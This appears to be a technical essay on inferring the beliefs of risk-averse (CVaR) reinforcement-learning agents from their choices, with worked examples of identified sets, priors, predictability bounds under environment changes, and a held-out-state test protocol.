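A belief that fits a long record need not be close to the agent's own. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which it converges to the agent's own as the record grows. The alternatives offered must eventually include some arbitrarily close to each possible alternative, and the agent must eventually choose between every two of those offered. Preferences must also be locally strict, meaning that near any pair in which $x$ is at least as good as $y$ there is another pair in which the first is strictly better. This rules out total indifference, which fits any record. The class of preferences considered must also be closed, meaning that it includes the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.

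Chambers and colleagues show why the last condition matters with an example in which someone prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter never offers 0. For any finite record, some locally strict preference fits every choice but ranks 0 as highly as 1. As the record grows, these preferences converge to one that is still wrong about 0. They had already warned in *Preference Identification* (2018) that a large finite record may not give a close approximation of the preference, even when an infinite record would identify it exactly.

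CVaR preferences over a finite set of states satisfy the conditions on preferences if $\alpha$ is bounded away from 0, because adding the same small amount to every outcome of an act always makes it strictly better, and the possible values of $P$ and $\alpha$ form a closed and bounded set. So with enough varied offers, any CVaR preference that fits the record converges to the agent's own. But a ranking determines only the caps, so the identified set for the probabilities of two common states never shrinks to a point. A policy with a fixed menu doesn't meet the condition on offers.

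For choices that contain errors, Chambers and colleagues pick the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. This works without a model of the errors, as long as the chooser takes the better option more than half the time and random offers almost never produce a tie. If the class of preferences isn't too rich, the number of choices required grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{r^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

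where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The gap $r$ measures how much more often the chooser's answers agree with the true preference than with any preference outside the accepted margin of error. Halving $r$ quadruples this number. *Recovering utility* (2023) derives related bounds for utility functions and requires the better option to stay ahead by a fixed margin. IQN can break even the weaker requirement, because with very rare losses its sampled quantiles can make the worse act the more frequent choice.

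### Incomplete rankings of events

Sometimes the observer only needs to know which of two events the agent considers more likely. A finite record will usually rank some pairs of events and leave others unranked. In *Subjective multi-prior probability*, Alon and Lehrer (2012) represent such an incomplete ranking by a set of probabilities. One event is ranked at least as likely as another exactly when every probability in the set makes it at least as likely. Adding comparisons shrinks the largest such set, but with finitely many states, even a complete ranking can leave more than one probability in it.

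Their central axiom also fills in missing comparisons. Suppose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are mutually exclusive events, and the agent considers "$a$ or $c$" at least as likely as "$b$ or $d$", and "$a$ or $d$" at least as likely as "$b$ or $c$". Adding the two comparisons gives $2P(a)\ge 2P(b)$, since $c$ and $d$ cancel. The axiom therefore requires the agent to consider $a$ at least as likely as $b$, even without a direct comparison. For finitely many states, this axiom and three simple ones guarantee that the representation exists.

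An observer who ranks events by probability from a CVaR agent's choices between penalty acts has to allow for ties. If the agent picks the penalty on $A$ over an equal penalty on $B$, then either $P(A)\le P(B)$ or $P(B)\ge\alpha$. If the agent would also pay a small extra amount to have the penalty on $A$ instead of $B$, then $A$'s probability capped at $\alpha$ must be lower than $B$'s, so $P(A)<P(B)$.

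### Reporting the set or a posterior

A Bayesian observer starts with a prior distribution over the agent's possible beliefs and updates it after each choice. The resulting posterior can give a single best estimate, but the prior determines where in the identified set that estimate falls. In the opening example, with $\alpha=0.1$, a uniform prior over $p$ gives a posterior mean of 0.035, a prior uniform over the logarithm of $p$ gives 0.033, and an exponential prior with a mean of 0.01 gives 0.028. If the agent never makes mistakes, repeating the same two offers a thousand times changes none of these figures.

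The prior matters even more when the set of beliefs consistent with the choices has separate pieces. For the robot that turned down both alternatives, a uniform prior over all beliefs puts 99.95 percent of the posterior probability on the piece where both dangers have a probability of at least 0.06. If the probability of each danger instead has an independent exponential prior with a mean of 0.01, more than 99.99 percent falls on the other piece.

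The observer can separate the effect of the data from that of the prior by dividing the posterior density by the prior density. The result is proportional to the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under each belief. Where the likelihood is flat, the posterior takes its shape from the prior. She can be misled if she checks only whether the posterior has moved. Suppose she takes $\alpha$ to be uniform between 0.05 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.125, and gives $p$ an independent uniform prior. After the robot pays 2 and refuses to pay 5, the mean of $\alpha$ rises to 0.14 because a larger $\alpha$ is compatible with a wider range of $p$, even though every $\alpha$ in the range can explain both choices equally well. If she gives the ratio $p/\alpha$ an independent prior instead, the mean of $\alpha$ stays at 0.125.

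A compromise is to use many priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes an approach by Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa that uses one prior for what the data can reveal and allows every distribution for the rest. Here the observer could give $p/\alpha$ a uniform prior and allow any distribution of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.2. The posterior mean of $p$ then lies between 0.0175 and 0.07, which is narrower than the full range of 0.01 to 0.10 but doesn't depend on a guess about $\alpha$.

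Lim warns against extra restrictions on such a set of priors. In his example, a planner considers only priors under which a policy's expected effect is zero, so the policy looks neutral before a study. If she takes the worst case separately after each possible result of the study, always approving the policy looks harmful on average, and a more accurate study makes it look worse. Each worst case uses a different prior, and their combination violates the original restriction. Lim proves that this inconsistency disappears exactly when the restrictions apply separately within each group of possibilities that the data can't distinguish. A requirement that $\alpha$ average 0.125 across all values of $p/\alpha$ would not meet this condition.

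### Choosing the next question

The observer can compute the identified set that each possible answer to a question would leave, and choose the question whose less informative answer leaves the smallest range for $p$. With $p$ between 0.01 and 0.10 and $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.2, the highest possible $p$ is ten times the lowest. The best further offer of the same kind, a payment of about 3.2, reduces this factor to 6.3. She could instead use a twenty-sided die that the robot has learned is fair, and offer it a choice between paying 5 and losing 10 if the die shows a 1. The robot pays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.1, and either answer reduces the factor to 5, so the die question is better even though it is unrelated to the original risk. If she only asked about paying to avoid the original risk, she could narrow $p/\alpha$ to a single number and still be left with a factor of 4.

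When the set of consistent beliefs has separate pieces, one question can rule out a whole piece. Suppose the robot with the two dangers is asked whether it would accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid the risk of losing 10 on the ice. It would refuse if its belief were in the first piece, where the risk is worth −2 at worst, and accept if its belief were in the second, where the risk is worth −6 or less.

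Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show how much it can matter whether the observer chooses the questions. They study choosers whose utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. These include agents that maximise their mean return, for whom the weights are their probabilities. An observer who passively receives error-free comparisons can efficiently learn to predict further comparisons of the same kind, but for many distributions of comparisons she can't recover the weights. If she picks the comparisons herself, she can recover them efficiently. An observer with a log of a robot's ordinary deliveries may therefore be able to predict its choices on similar deliveries but learn little about its probabilities.

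### When to stop

The observer can stop once every belief in the set implies the same answer to her question. For example, the two choices are enough to tell her whether the robot would give up 6 to avoid the original risk. It would refuse, whatever its $\alpha$, because $p/\alpha$ is at most 0.5. But if an operator plans to set $\alpha$ to 0.05 without retraining the robot, the observer has to continue, because the value of the risk could then be anywhere from −2 to −10.

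A few choices can be enough to predict a person's later ones. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of a person's later choices when given 13 of their choices between lotteries, and 71 percent when given the person's own written description of their preferences. Two choices were enough to match the 71 percent achieved with the written description.

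If the beliefs still give different answers, she should stop and report the whole set when no available question can distinguish them, as with two beliefs that have the same caps. She should also stop when the range is as narrow as the critic's errors allow.

### When no belief fits

If the robot pays 5 to avoid the risk on one occasion and refuses to pay 2 on another, the first choice implies that $p$ is at least 0.05 and the second that it is at most 0.02, so the identified set is empty. Either the robot made a mistake, the observer has assumed the wrong objective, or the choices did not come from a single belief.

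An observer who asks only questions that divide the remaining beliefs will never discover that no belief fits the robot's choices, since either answer leaves some beliefs. She also needs to ask questions for which every remaining belief implies the same answer. For similar reasons, Polisson and colleagues judge a test by its power, the probability that random choices would fail it. With one offer to pay 2 and one to pay 5, three of the four possible pairs of answers fit some belief, so a robot that answered at random would pass three times in four.

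The simplest check for noise is to repeat the conflicting questions. If the answers vary, the observer can keep every belief that contradicts at most a few choices. With 20 questions and an independent 5 percent chance of error on each, the true belief contradicts at most three answers 98 percent of the time. To account for steady errors in the learned values, she can allow each chosen act to be somewhat worse than the rejected one, and find the smallest allowance that lets some belief fit all the choices. Polisson and colleagues use a similar index, due to the economist Sydney Afriat, which measures how much a buyer's budgets must shrink for the purchases to fit. In the example, an allowance of 1.5 is enough for the belief $p=0.035$ to fit. If simulations show that the critic's errors are that large, noise explains the conflict.

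When the conflict is steady and too large for such errors to explain, the observer should try other objectives. For example, if she assumes that the robot maximises its mean return, no beliefs are consistent with its willingness to pay to avoid the crash, the jam and the locked gate. If she assumes that it maximises CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$, some beliefs are.

If no plausible objective makes the choices consistent, she can look for the smallest group of choices that conflict. Suppose the robot always pays 5 at the north door and always refuses to pay 2 at the south door, although the risk is the same at both. Its choices fit a belief of at least 0.05 at the north door and at most 0.02 at the south door, and she should use each belief only for predictions about that door.

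A more flexible objective doesn't always remove the conflict. *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, reports tests of this kind on people's choices in experimental markets. Most people's choices fitted some utility function and changed with prices in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to be consistent with it. Maxmin expected utility, which is more flexible, didn't explain any more of the choices.

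## What visited states imply about unvisited ones

A cautious agent stops visiting states it believes are dangerous, so it leaves no record of later choices there, where its beliefs about danger matter most. An observer has to infer those beliefs from what the agent does elsewhere.

Some of the missing states are only untested. The observer has not seen the agent choose in them, but the agent may know them well from training. She can often fill this gap by placing the agent in those states in a simulator. Unvisited states are missing from the agent's training too, so the agent has no experience of them to reveal.

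### How little a detour reveals

Suppose the delivery robot has $\alpha=0.1$ and accepts a detour that costs 2 to avoid a possible loss of 20. It values the risk at $-200p$ if $p$, the probability it gives the loss, is at most 0.1, so the detour shows only that $p$ is at least 0.01. A robot with $p=0.02$ makes the same choice, and so does a robot that is certain of the loss. In general, a detour of cost $d$ that avoids a loss of $L$ shows that

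$$p\ge\frac{\alpha d}{L}.$$

A thousand more detours leave this lower limit on $p$ at 0.01. Only a refusal to detour can give an upper limit, and a robot that always has an easy way round never refuses. The lower limit is also weakest for the most cautious agents. The same detour would imply a $p$ of at least 0.1 for a risk-neutral robot, but only at least 0.001 for a robot with $\alpha=0.01$.

The observer can't infer the robot's beliefs about the yard by assuming they are correct. A robot that underestimates the risk keeps crossing and may discover its mistake, while one that overestimates the risk stays away, so its estimate never improves. Robots that avoid the yard will therefore tend to overestimate its danger, even if their estimates were initially right on average.

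### The guarded maze

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a maze where avoidance has this effect. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. In 20 percent of episodes, a guard stands on the short path and imposes a random penalty with a mean of 32 points. The agent sees only its own position. Averaged over all short trips, the penalty is 6.4 points, which is less than the deduction for the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return. But the penalties follow an exponential distribution and average about 76 points in the worst twentieth of short trips, so the long path is much better at $\alpha=0.05$.

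Their training method, CeSoR, exposes the agent to bad conditions by making the guard appear more often and increasing its penalty. Once the agent had learned to take the long path, the guard no longer affected its returns, and CeSoR's guard settings drifted back to their original values. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that a risk-averse agent can be "entirely insensitive to the environment conditions".

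The agent's path is correspondingly weak evidence of what it believes about the guard. Its mean score was 2, compared with 4 for a risk-neutral agent, which implies that the long path loses about 8 more points to steps. An agent that maximised CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ and knew how large the payments were would accept that loss whether it gave the guard a probability of just over 1 percent or expected a guard on every trip.

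Avoidance hides less in the same paper's driving task, where the agent has to follow another car closely, so the other driver's turns and emergency stops still affect its returns after training.

An agent can also avoid something harmless. The standard CVaR method that Greenberg and colleagues used for comparison learns only from the worst 5 percent of episodes. Early in training, up to half of its episodes reached the target by the long path, but none of these were among the worst 5 percent, so it never learned to prefer that path. It took neither path and lost 32 points every time. A QR-DQN agent trained to maximise CVaR got the same score. An observer who took this avoidance of the long path as evidence of a belief would infer that the agent expected a similar guard at least 5 percent of the time on that path, which never has one.

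### Ruling out an action after a change

Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer with unlimited data from an agent's training environment can predict about the agent's behaviour in a changed environment. They assume that the agent maximises its mean utility under an internal causal model, with utility between 0 and 1. They also assume that the agent is grounded in the training environment, meaning that its model gives the correct distribution of every observed variable for every decision.

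Grounding requires more than good performance, since a robot that always goes round the yard may do well while being quite wrong about the ice. The observer's data must also include every decision in every situation. Bellot and colleagues note that this excludes a fully deterministic policy, but suggest that an agent that explores before settling on a policy could provide such data. For a cautious robot, the observer would need the log of its early crossings, because it doesn't cross the yard in later deliveries.

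Suppose an intervention fixes some variable $Z$ at $z$. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all decisions but one.

The intervention changes nothing in cases where $Z$ would have been $z$ anyway, so the observer knows how each decision turns out there. In the other cases, the utility could be anything from 0 to 1. Decision $d$ therefore has a mean utility $Y$ between

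$$\ell_d=P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_d=P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]+1-P_d(z),$$

where the subscript $d$ refers to the training data for that decision. The observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ has $\ell_d>u_{d^*}$. If no decision satisfies this, then for any pair of decisions there are two models that fit the data equally well and rank the pair in opposite ways.

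The agent may also see some context $c$ before it decides. For each decision $d$, let $k_d$ be the share of training cases with both context $c$ and $Z=z$, $\mu_d$ the mean utility in those cases, and $r_d$ the share of all cases in which $Z$ was not $z$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{k_d\,\mu_d}{k_d+r_d}>\frac{k_{d^*}\,\mu_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+r_{d^*}} .$$

The denominators allow for the possibility that every unfamiliar case has context $c$ after the intervention.

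### The medical example

In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The blood pressure variable $Z$ equals 1 for 40 percent of patients. Some patients will take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1, and the observer wants to know which treatment the system will choose for these patients.

| Treatment | Success in training | Success when $Z=1$ in training | Possible success with the drug |
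|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 40% to 100% |

Treatment B was better in training, both overall and among patients with $Z=1$. Even so, the system's preference for B over A, measured as the difference in expected success, could be as low as $0.4-0.8=-0.4$. Its preference for A over B could be as low as $0.2-1=-0.8$. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

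Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the training data. In one, the drug makes B succeed for 80 percent of patients and A for 20 percent. In the other, B succeeds for 40 percent and A for 80 percent. The patients whose blood pressure was already at 1 may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways, so they may respond differently to the treatments.

If a share $w$ of training patients had $Z=1$, and A still succeeded for 50 percent of them and B for 100 percent, B's advantage would be at least $w-(1-0.5w)=1.5w-1$. The observer could therefore rule out A once $w$ exceeded two-thirds.

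### When nobody says what has changed

The observer knew exactly what the drug does. Suppose instead that the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different at a new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the training data, the observer then cannot rule out any value from −1 to 1 for the system's preference between any two decisions. The system might believe, for example, that the change gives each patient whichever blood pressure makes treatment A succeed and B fail.

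Some information about the new environment can narrow the limits. If the system will treat older patients, 90 percent of whom have $Z=1$, and has this figure, its preference for B over A among patients with $Z=1$ is at least −0.55. Its preference for A over B could still be as low as −1. These limits may be wider than necessary, because Bellot and colleagues' formula for this case isn't exact. As the share of patients with $Z=1$ rises to 100 percent, the limits return to −0.4 and −0.8.

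### When the agent is only roughly right

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption of grounding by letting the system's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, so up to a tenth of the probability can be in the wrong place. The two limits then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated these limits by trying random distributions within the tolerance. Moving a tenth of the probability in the way that lowers each limit most gives −0.6 and −0.9, so the random search missed the minimums. An observer who wants a guarantee should calculate the minimum directly.

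If the agent might accept a decision up to $\lambda$ worse than the best, the observer should rule out $d^*$ only when another decision is certain to be better by more than $\lambda$. To allow for errors in a critic whose learned values can each be wrong by as much as $e$, the observer can set $\lambda=2e$.

The agent may also have learned to pursue something other than the recorded utility. Suppose the agent's own utility indicates success in at least 90 percent of the cases where the recorded utility does. Bellot and colleagues' limits then become −0.64 and −0.82. If the two utilities could be unrelated, both limits fall to −1 and the data provide no information about what the agent will do.

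### The same example with a cautious agent

The theorems assume that the agent maximises a mean, but the argument extends to CVaR when the only outcomes are success, worth 1, and failure, worth 0. As with the either-or goals, a decision that succeeds with probability $q$ has a CVaR of $1-(1-q)/\alpha$ if $q$ is above $1-\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. CVaR therefore ranks decisions with $q$ above $1-\alpha$ in the same order as the mean does and gives the rest the same value, 0. The observer can use this formula to convert the possible success rates in the medical example into possible CVaR values.

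| $\alpha$ | Value of A | Value of B | Lowest preference for B over A | Lowest preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ the system can't strictly prefer A, because A succeeds for at most 80 percent of patients under any model that fits the data. But the observer can't rule out that the system will choose A. Unless the system believes that B succeeds for more than 90 percent of patients, it is indifferent between the two, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

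To rule out $d^*$ for a CVaR agent, the observer needs a decision $d$ with

$$\ell_d>\max\left(1-\alpha,\;u_{d^*}\right).$$

Since $\ell_d$ can't exceed $P_d(z)$, the new condition must already have held in more than $1-\alpha$ of the training cases. At $\alpha=0.1$ that is more than 90 percent, whereas two-thirds was enough for the agent that maximised its mean. A cautious agent may be easy to predict in familiar conditions but hard to predict after a modest change.

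### Bounds on the tail

When there are more than two possible returns, limits on the mean are no longer enough. If returns lie between −10 and 10 and an action has a mean of 5, its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ could be 5, if the return is always 5, or −10, if the action returns −10 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise.

The observer needs limits on the worst returns themselves, which she can get by the same reasoning. Let $w$ be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, $G$ the distribution of returns in those cases, and $m$ the lowest possible return. The best possibility is that every unfamiliar case turns out well. The tail then consists only of familiar cases and, if $w$ is at least $\alpha$, the action's value is $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/w}(G)$. The worst possibility is that every unfamiliar case returns $m$. If $1-w$ is at least $\alpha$, these cases fill the tail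 and the value is $m$. Otherwise it is

$$\frac{(1-w)\,m+(\alpha-1+w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(G)}{\alpha},\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha-1+w}{w}.$$

Suppose the depot's staff salted the icy yard on 95 percent of mornings during training and will now salt it every morning. The detour always returns 6. On salted mornings, the short route returned −10 one time in a hundred and 10 otherwise. The observer can't assume that salt would have worked as well on the other mornings, since the staff may have left the yard unsalted when it was too cold for salt to melt the ice.

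| | Lowest value of the short route | Highest value of the short route | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that maximises its mean return | 8.81 | 9.81 | Crosses |
| Robot with $\alpha=0.1$ | −1.9 | 8.1 | None |

The 5 percent of unfamiliar mornings can lower the mean by at most 1, but they can make up half of the cautious robot's tail. The observer could predict that the cautious robot will cross only if the staff had salted the yard on about 99 percent of training mornings, compared with 81 percent for the other robot.

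These calculations apply to a single decision. In a longer episode, the observer has to bound the whole return that follows each action, which depends on the agent's later choices. If the agent maximises static CVaR, she also has to find these bounds for its current running total, and she may never have seen the agent reach the state with that total.

### Does the agent know about the change?

Bellot and colleagues' agent knows about the intervention and works out its consequences. A QR-DQN or IQN policy has no transition model to revise, and nobody can tell it that the yard now has salt. If the salt doesn't show up in the robot's input, the critic's outputs stay the same and the robot chooses as before. The observer can then predict its choice from past behaviour, but that choice doesn't reveal a belief about salted ice. If the salt does change the input, the robot's choice depends on how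 its network generalises to new inputs.

The bounds are still useful for these agents because they show which conclusions would follow from the training data alone if the agent reasoned well. More precise conclusions require a further assumption about the environment or the agent.

### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

One such assumption is that the same transition rules apply in different places. The observer relied on it when she combined the robot's choices at doors with detours of different lengths. With this assumption, an observer can use a place where the robot takes a risk to find the upper limit that is missing where the robot avoids the risk.

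The assumption could be false if one side of the yard is in shade and has thicker ice. Even if it is true of the ice, the robot's critic may imply different crash probabilities at different doors. The observer can look for evidence that these probabilities agree at the doors where she can test the robot. If she can set the robot's goals, she can also compare the transition probabilities that its choices imply in different places.

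Smoothness is a weaker assumption, requiring only that beliefs change gradually from one state to the next. If the robot's crash probability changes by at most 0.002 per metre, and lies between 0.01 and 0.03 at one point, then it lies between 0 and 0.04 five metres away. The observer can therefore bound the probability in places the robot never enters, although the bounds soon become too wide to be useful. Caution also widens the resulting range of values. For a loss of 20, a change of 0.002 in probability changes the mean return by 0.04, but the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ by 0.4.

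However, danger often changes abruptly between neighboring states. In the guarded maze, one step takes the agent from a place with no guard to one where payments average 76 points in the worst twentieth of episodes. An observer who extrapolated smoothly from the safe side would miss this. A network may still produce smooth estimates across such a boundary, so an assumption of smoothness could be correct for the agent's beliefs even though it is wrong for the true returns.

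Knowing the causal structure can narrow a wide range to a single prediction. In the medical example, suppose that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who had $Z=1$ in training then show how everyone would respond to the drug, so A succeeds for 50 percent and B for 100 percent. If the system also knows that there is no such hidden factor, it will choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under a weaker assumption, that the association between blood pressure and recovery is causal among patients who share some recorded characteristic.

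The training data cannot rule out a hidden factor. The second of the two models has one, and in that case the system would choose A. An observer who assumed there was none would wrongly predict the opposite choice with confidence, whereas from the wider limits she would have seen that she didn't know. Her inference also requires the system's model to share the assumed structure, and evidence that the assumption is true of patients doesn't show that the system relies on it.

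Of the assumptions, grounding in several environments is the one training can do most to support. Suppose a change will give the robot both a salted yard and new tyres. In its original environment it had both on 30 percent of mornings, so 70 percent of cases are unfamiliar. If it also trained at a depot that always salts its yard, and had new tyres on 60 percent of mornings there, only 40 percent of cases are unfamiliar. Bellot and colleagues prove that extra environments of this kind never widen the limits. The observer can also take the lower limit for one action from one environment and the upper limit for another action from a different environment.

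That freedom makes the result sensitive to mistakes. The observer uses the tightest limits, and those may come from an environment the agent is wrong about. A cautious agent is likely to be wrong about the parts it avoided, and adding environments doesn't help if it avoided the same danger in all of them. In the example above, a robot with $\alpha=0.1$ would also be unpredictable, because the 40 percent of cases that are unfamiliar are more than enough to fill its tail.

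The observer can test whether beliefs carry over by inferring them from all but one environment and using them to predict the agent's choices in the remaining one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does something similar, fitting a model on two domains and testing it on a third. For a cautious agent, the held-out environment should contain a danger that the agent can't avoid without giving up much reward. Otherwise the agent will take the detour there too, and the observer could predict that correctly from almost any belief.

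## Checking predictions in states the agent never visited

A critic outputs a full set of quantiles for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. If the delivery robot has never crossed the station yard, an observer can still show the network a picture of the yard and calculate, for example, a CVaR of 4 for crossing it. The robot would act on that figure if it went there. Whether the figure reveals a belief about the station yard depends on how the critic arrived at it.

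### What a critic's output in a new state consists of

Part of the output may be left over from before training. In a table with one entry for each state and action, the entry for an untried action keeps its starting value. If all entries start at 0, a 0 for an untried route reflects only the programmer's choice of starting value. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) accounts for this in its definition of extrapolation error, in which an untried action leads to an artificial end state with a reward equal to the starting estimate.

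Training a network in one yard also changes its output for other yards, which can mislead an observer. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving agent at a roundabout, trained with conservative Q-learning, which estimates mean returns from recorded data. In training, the four surrounding vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles, and in the test they were a mixture. The agent's estimates for mixed traffic stayed close to those for familiar traffic, whether the episode went well or failed. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network had memorised its values, so the similar estimates may not mean that the agent considered mixed traffic equally safe.

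The rest comes from bootstrapping. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is dangerous for agents that learn only from a fixed log, because the target uses the next action with the highest estimate, which may not appear in the log. Suppose the logged robot always takes the main road, which returns 6, and the critic happens to estimate 9 for an alley it has never entered. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate ten steps earlier becomes 8.1 instead of 5.4, so the error has spread to states that the log does cover.

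A robot that learns by acting would try the alley and correct the estimate of 9. As in the icy yard, the errors that remain are mostly pessimistic, because those keep the robot away. Risk aversion adds to these errors, because a predicted spread with no basis in experience is enough to make the robot avoid a route. If the critic gives the alley a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, the alley's CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 5.2, and the robot prefers the main road.

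Nothing in the critic's output shows that a prediction for an unvisited state is a guess. Prasad tried to detect false predictions about risk in visited states, using 13 features of the shape of the critic's output, but this worked no better than flagging the largest predictions.

### Does this count as a belief?

People have opinions about places they have never been. An agent's prediction about a state it never visited is arguably a belief too, because it drives the agent's actions, which is what matters on the as-if reading.

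On the other hand, the robot's experience may not support the number, and the same training with different random starting weights might have produced a different number. The number may also predict very little. A belief about the station yard should help predict many choices there, but a single output of the critic predicts only the choice that uses it.

So it is reasonable to require that one attributed probability fit several choices in the new place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether agents' goals show a similar consistency outside training. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair. The 276 pairs included a colour and two shapes that no agent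 had trained on, and training had not rewarded the agents for ranking objects in this way.

Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's object pairs to fit a score for each object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. In an analysis of 108 agents, the predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Preferences that the training rewards had not determined were therefore fairly consistent.

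This is encouraging, but an observer of a CVaR agent can't rely on it. The scores came from other choices in unfamiliar mazes, so the experiment doesn't show that choices in familiar states would have predicted the same results. The scores also measure which objects the agents pursue, not the probabilities they assign. The agents were trained with PPO, which optimizes a policy directly, and Brown and Young leave value-based methods such as DQN to future work.

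### Value-based and cautious agents outside their training range

The best evidence on value-based agents concerns how well they perform in changed environments. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained Atari agents on altered games, most of them easier than the originals. In one altered version of Freeway, for example, the chicken has to avoid cars that don't move. The agents included DQN and the distributional agent C51. About 130 people also practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both that game and its altered version.

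People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. The others did worse, including C51, which learns a return distribution.

*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025) reports a similar fall for a Double DQN driving agent, from an average reward of 762 on the training road to 78 on an unfamiliar coastal road. Some of the fall may be due to the road itself, because all seven methods compared lost at least two-thirds of their reward, including one that only copied demonstrations.

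Other value-based agents perform better in unfamiliar states. *DiSA-IQL* (2025) trained a soft robot arm to reach targets on its left, then tested it on both sides. The arm reached 91.2 percent of 500 test points, but these appear to include points on the familiar side. If half the points were on that side and the arm reached all of those, it reached 82.4 percent of the points on the unfamiliar side.

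A cautious objective doesn't guarantee cautious results in new conditions. *DiffCVaR* (2026) compares ways of steering a robot through more obstacles than it met in training. A controller that used CVaR to keep its distance from obstacles collided in 59.6 percent of trials, compared with 57.6 percent for an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy. The paper's method, which adapts its level of risk, reduced collisions to 7.8 percent but took more than twice as long. None of these controllers chose actions using the quantiles of a distributional critic, so the figures don't carry over directly to QR-DQN or IQN.

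An agent can perform poorly and still be predictable. If it reacts to the wrong thing, it may fail in a way that an observer could have predicted exactly. To find out whether inferred beliefs predict the agent's choices, the observer has to compare the predicted choices with the actual ones, not just measure performance.

### A test with held-out states

1. Choose the states to hold out, preferably before training, and block them in the simulator. If the agent has already trained, use its log to find states that it never visited.
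2. Infer the agent's beliefs from its choices in visited states, and write down the assumption that carries them over, such as "the ice follows the same rules in every yard".
3. For each held-out state, record the predicted choice before looking. If different beliefs in the identified set imply different choices, record "either".
4. Place the agent in the state with learning and exploration switched off. If it tracks a running total, set that too.
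5. Compare the predictions with the choices, and with the predictions of some simple baselines.

For example, suppose the robot has $\alpha=0.1$ and its earlier choices put the crash probability between 0.02 and 0.05. If crossing returns 10 when the robot gets across safely and −10 when it crashes, the crossing is worth between 0 and 6 to the robot. The observer predicts a detour if the detour returns 8 and a crossing if the detour returns −1. If the detour returns 3, the inferred range allows either choice. She must not read the critic's output for the held-out state before predicting, because the action rule uses that output and a correct prediction would not be evidence for the inferred belief.

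Holding out states at random makes the test too easy. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may handle held-out goals by interpolating between nearby training goals. The paper therefore places goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in the test. For the robot, the observer could hold out whole yards instead of single doors.

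The most useful baseline is to predict that the agent will repeat its choice from the nearest known state, with "nearest" defined in advance. Other baselines are to predict the agent's most common choice everywhere, or the choice of an agent that maximises its mean return. If a cautious robot takes the detour at 95 percent of doors, always predicting a detour is 95 percent accurate, so high accuracy alone is not enough. An observer should also get no credit for predicting "either". If she predicts a single choice in 60 of 100 states and is right in 57 of them, she should report both the 95 percent accuracy and the 40 states without a prediction.

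Checking whether the agent's belief is true requires a separate score based on simulated returns. One option is Prasad's measure of how much CVaR one loses by taking the action the critic rates as safer instead of the action that is actually safer. His results varied widely between games even in visited states, and there is no reason to expect better results in states the agents never visited.

### How many placements are enough

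If the observer's predictions are wrong with probability $e$, she will get $n$ independent predictions right in a row with probability $(1-e)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, she needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} .$$

If she sees no errors in the same number of placements, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below $e$. If she sees any, she needs more placements to reach that conclusion.

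| Error rate to rule out | Placements with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Many good predictors fail the smallest tests. An observer who is wrong only 2 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of making no errors in 29 placements, but an 88 percent chance of making at most two in 61. She should choose the number of placements and the number of errors allowed before she starts.

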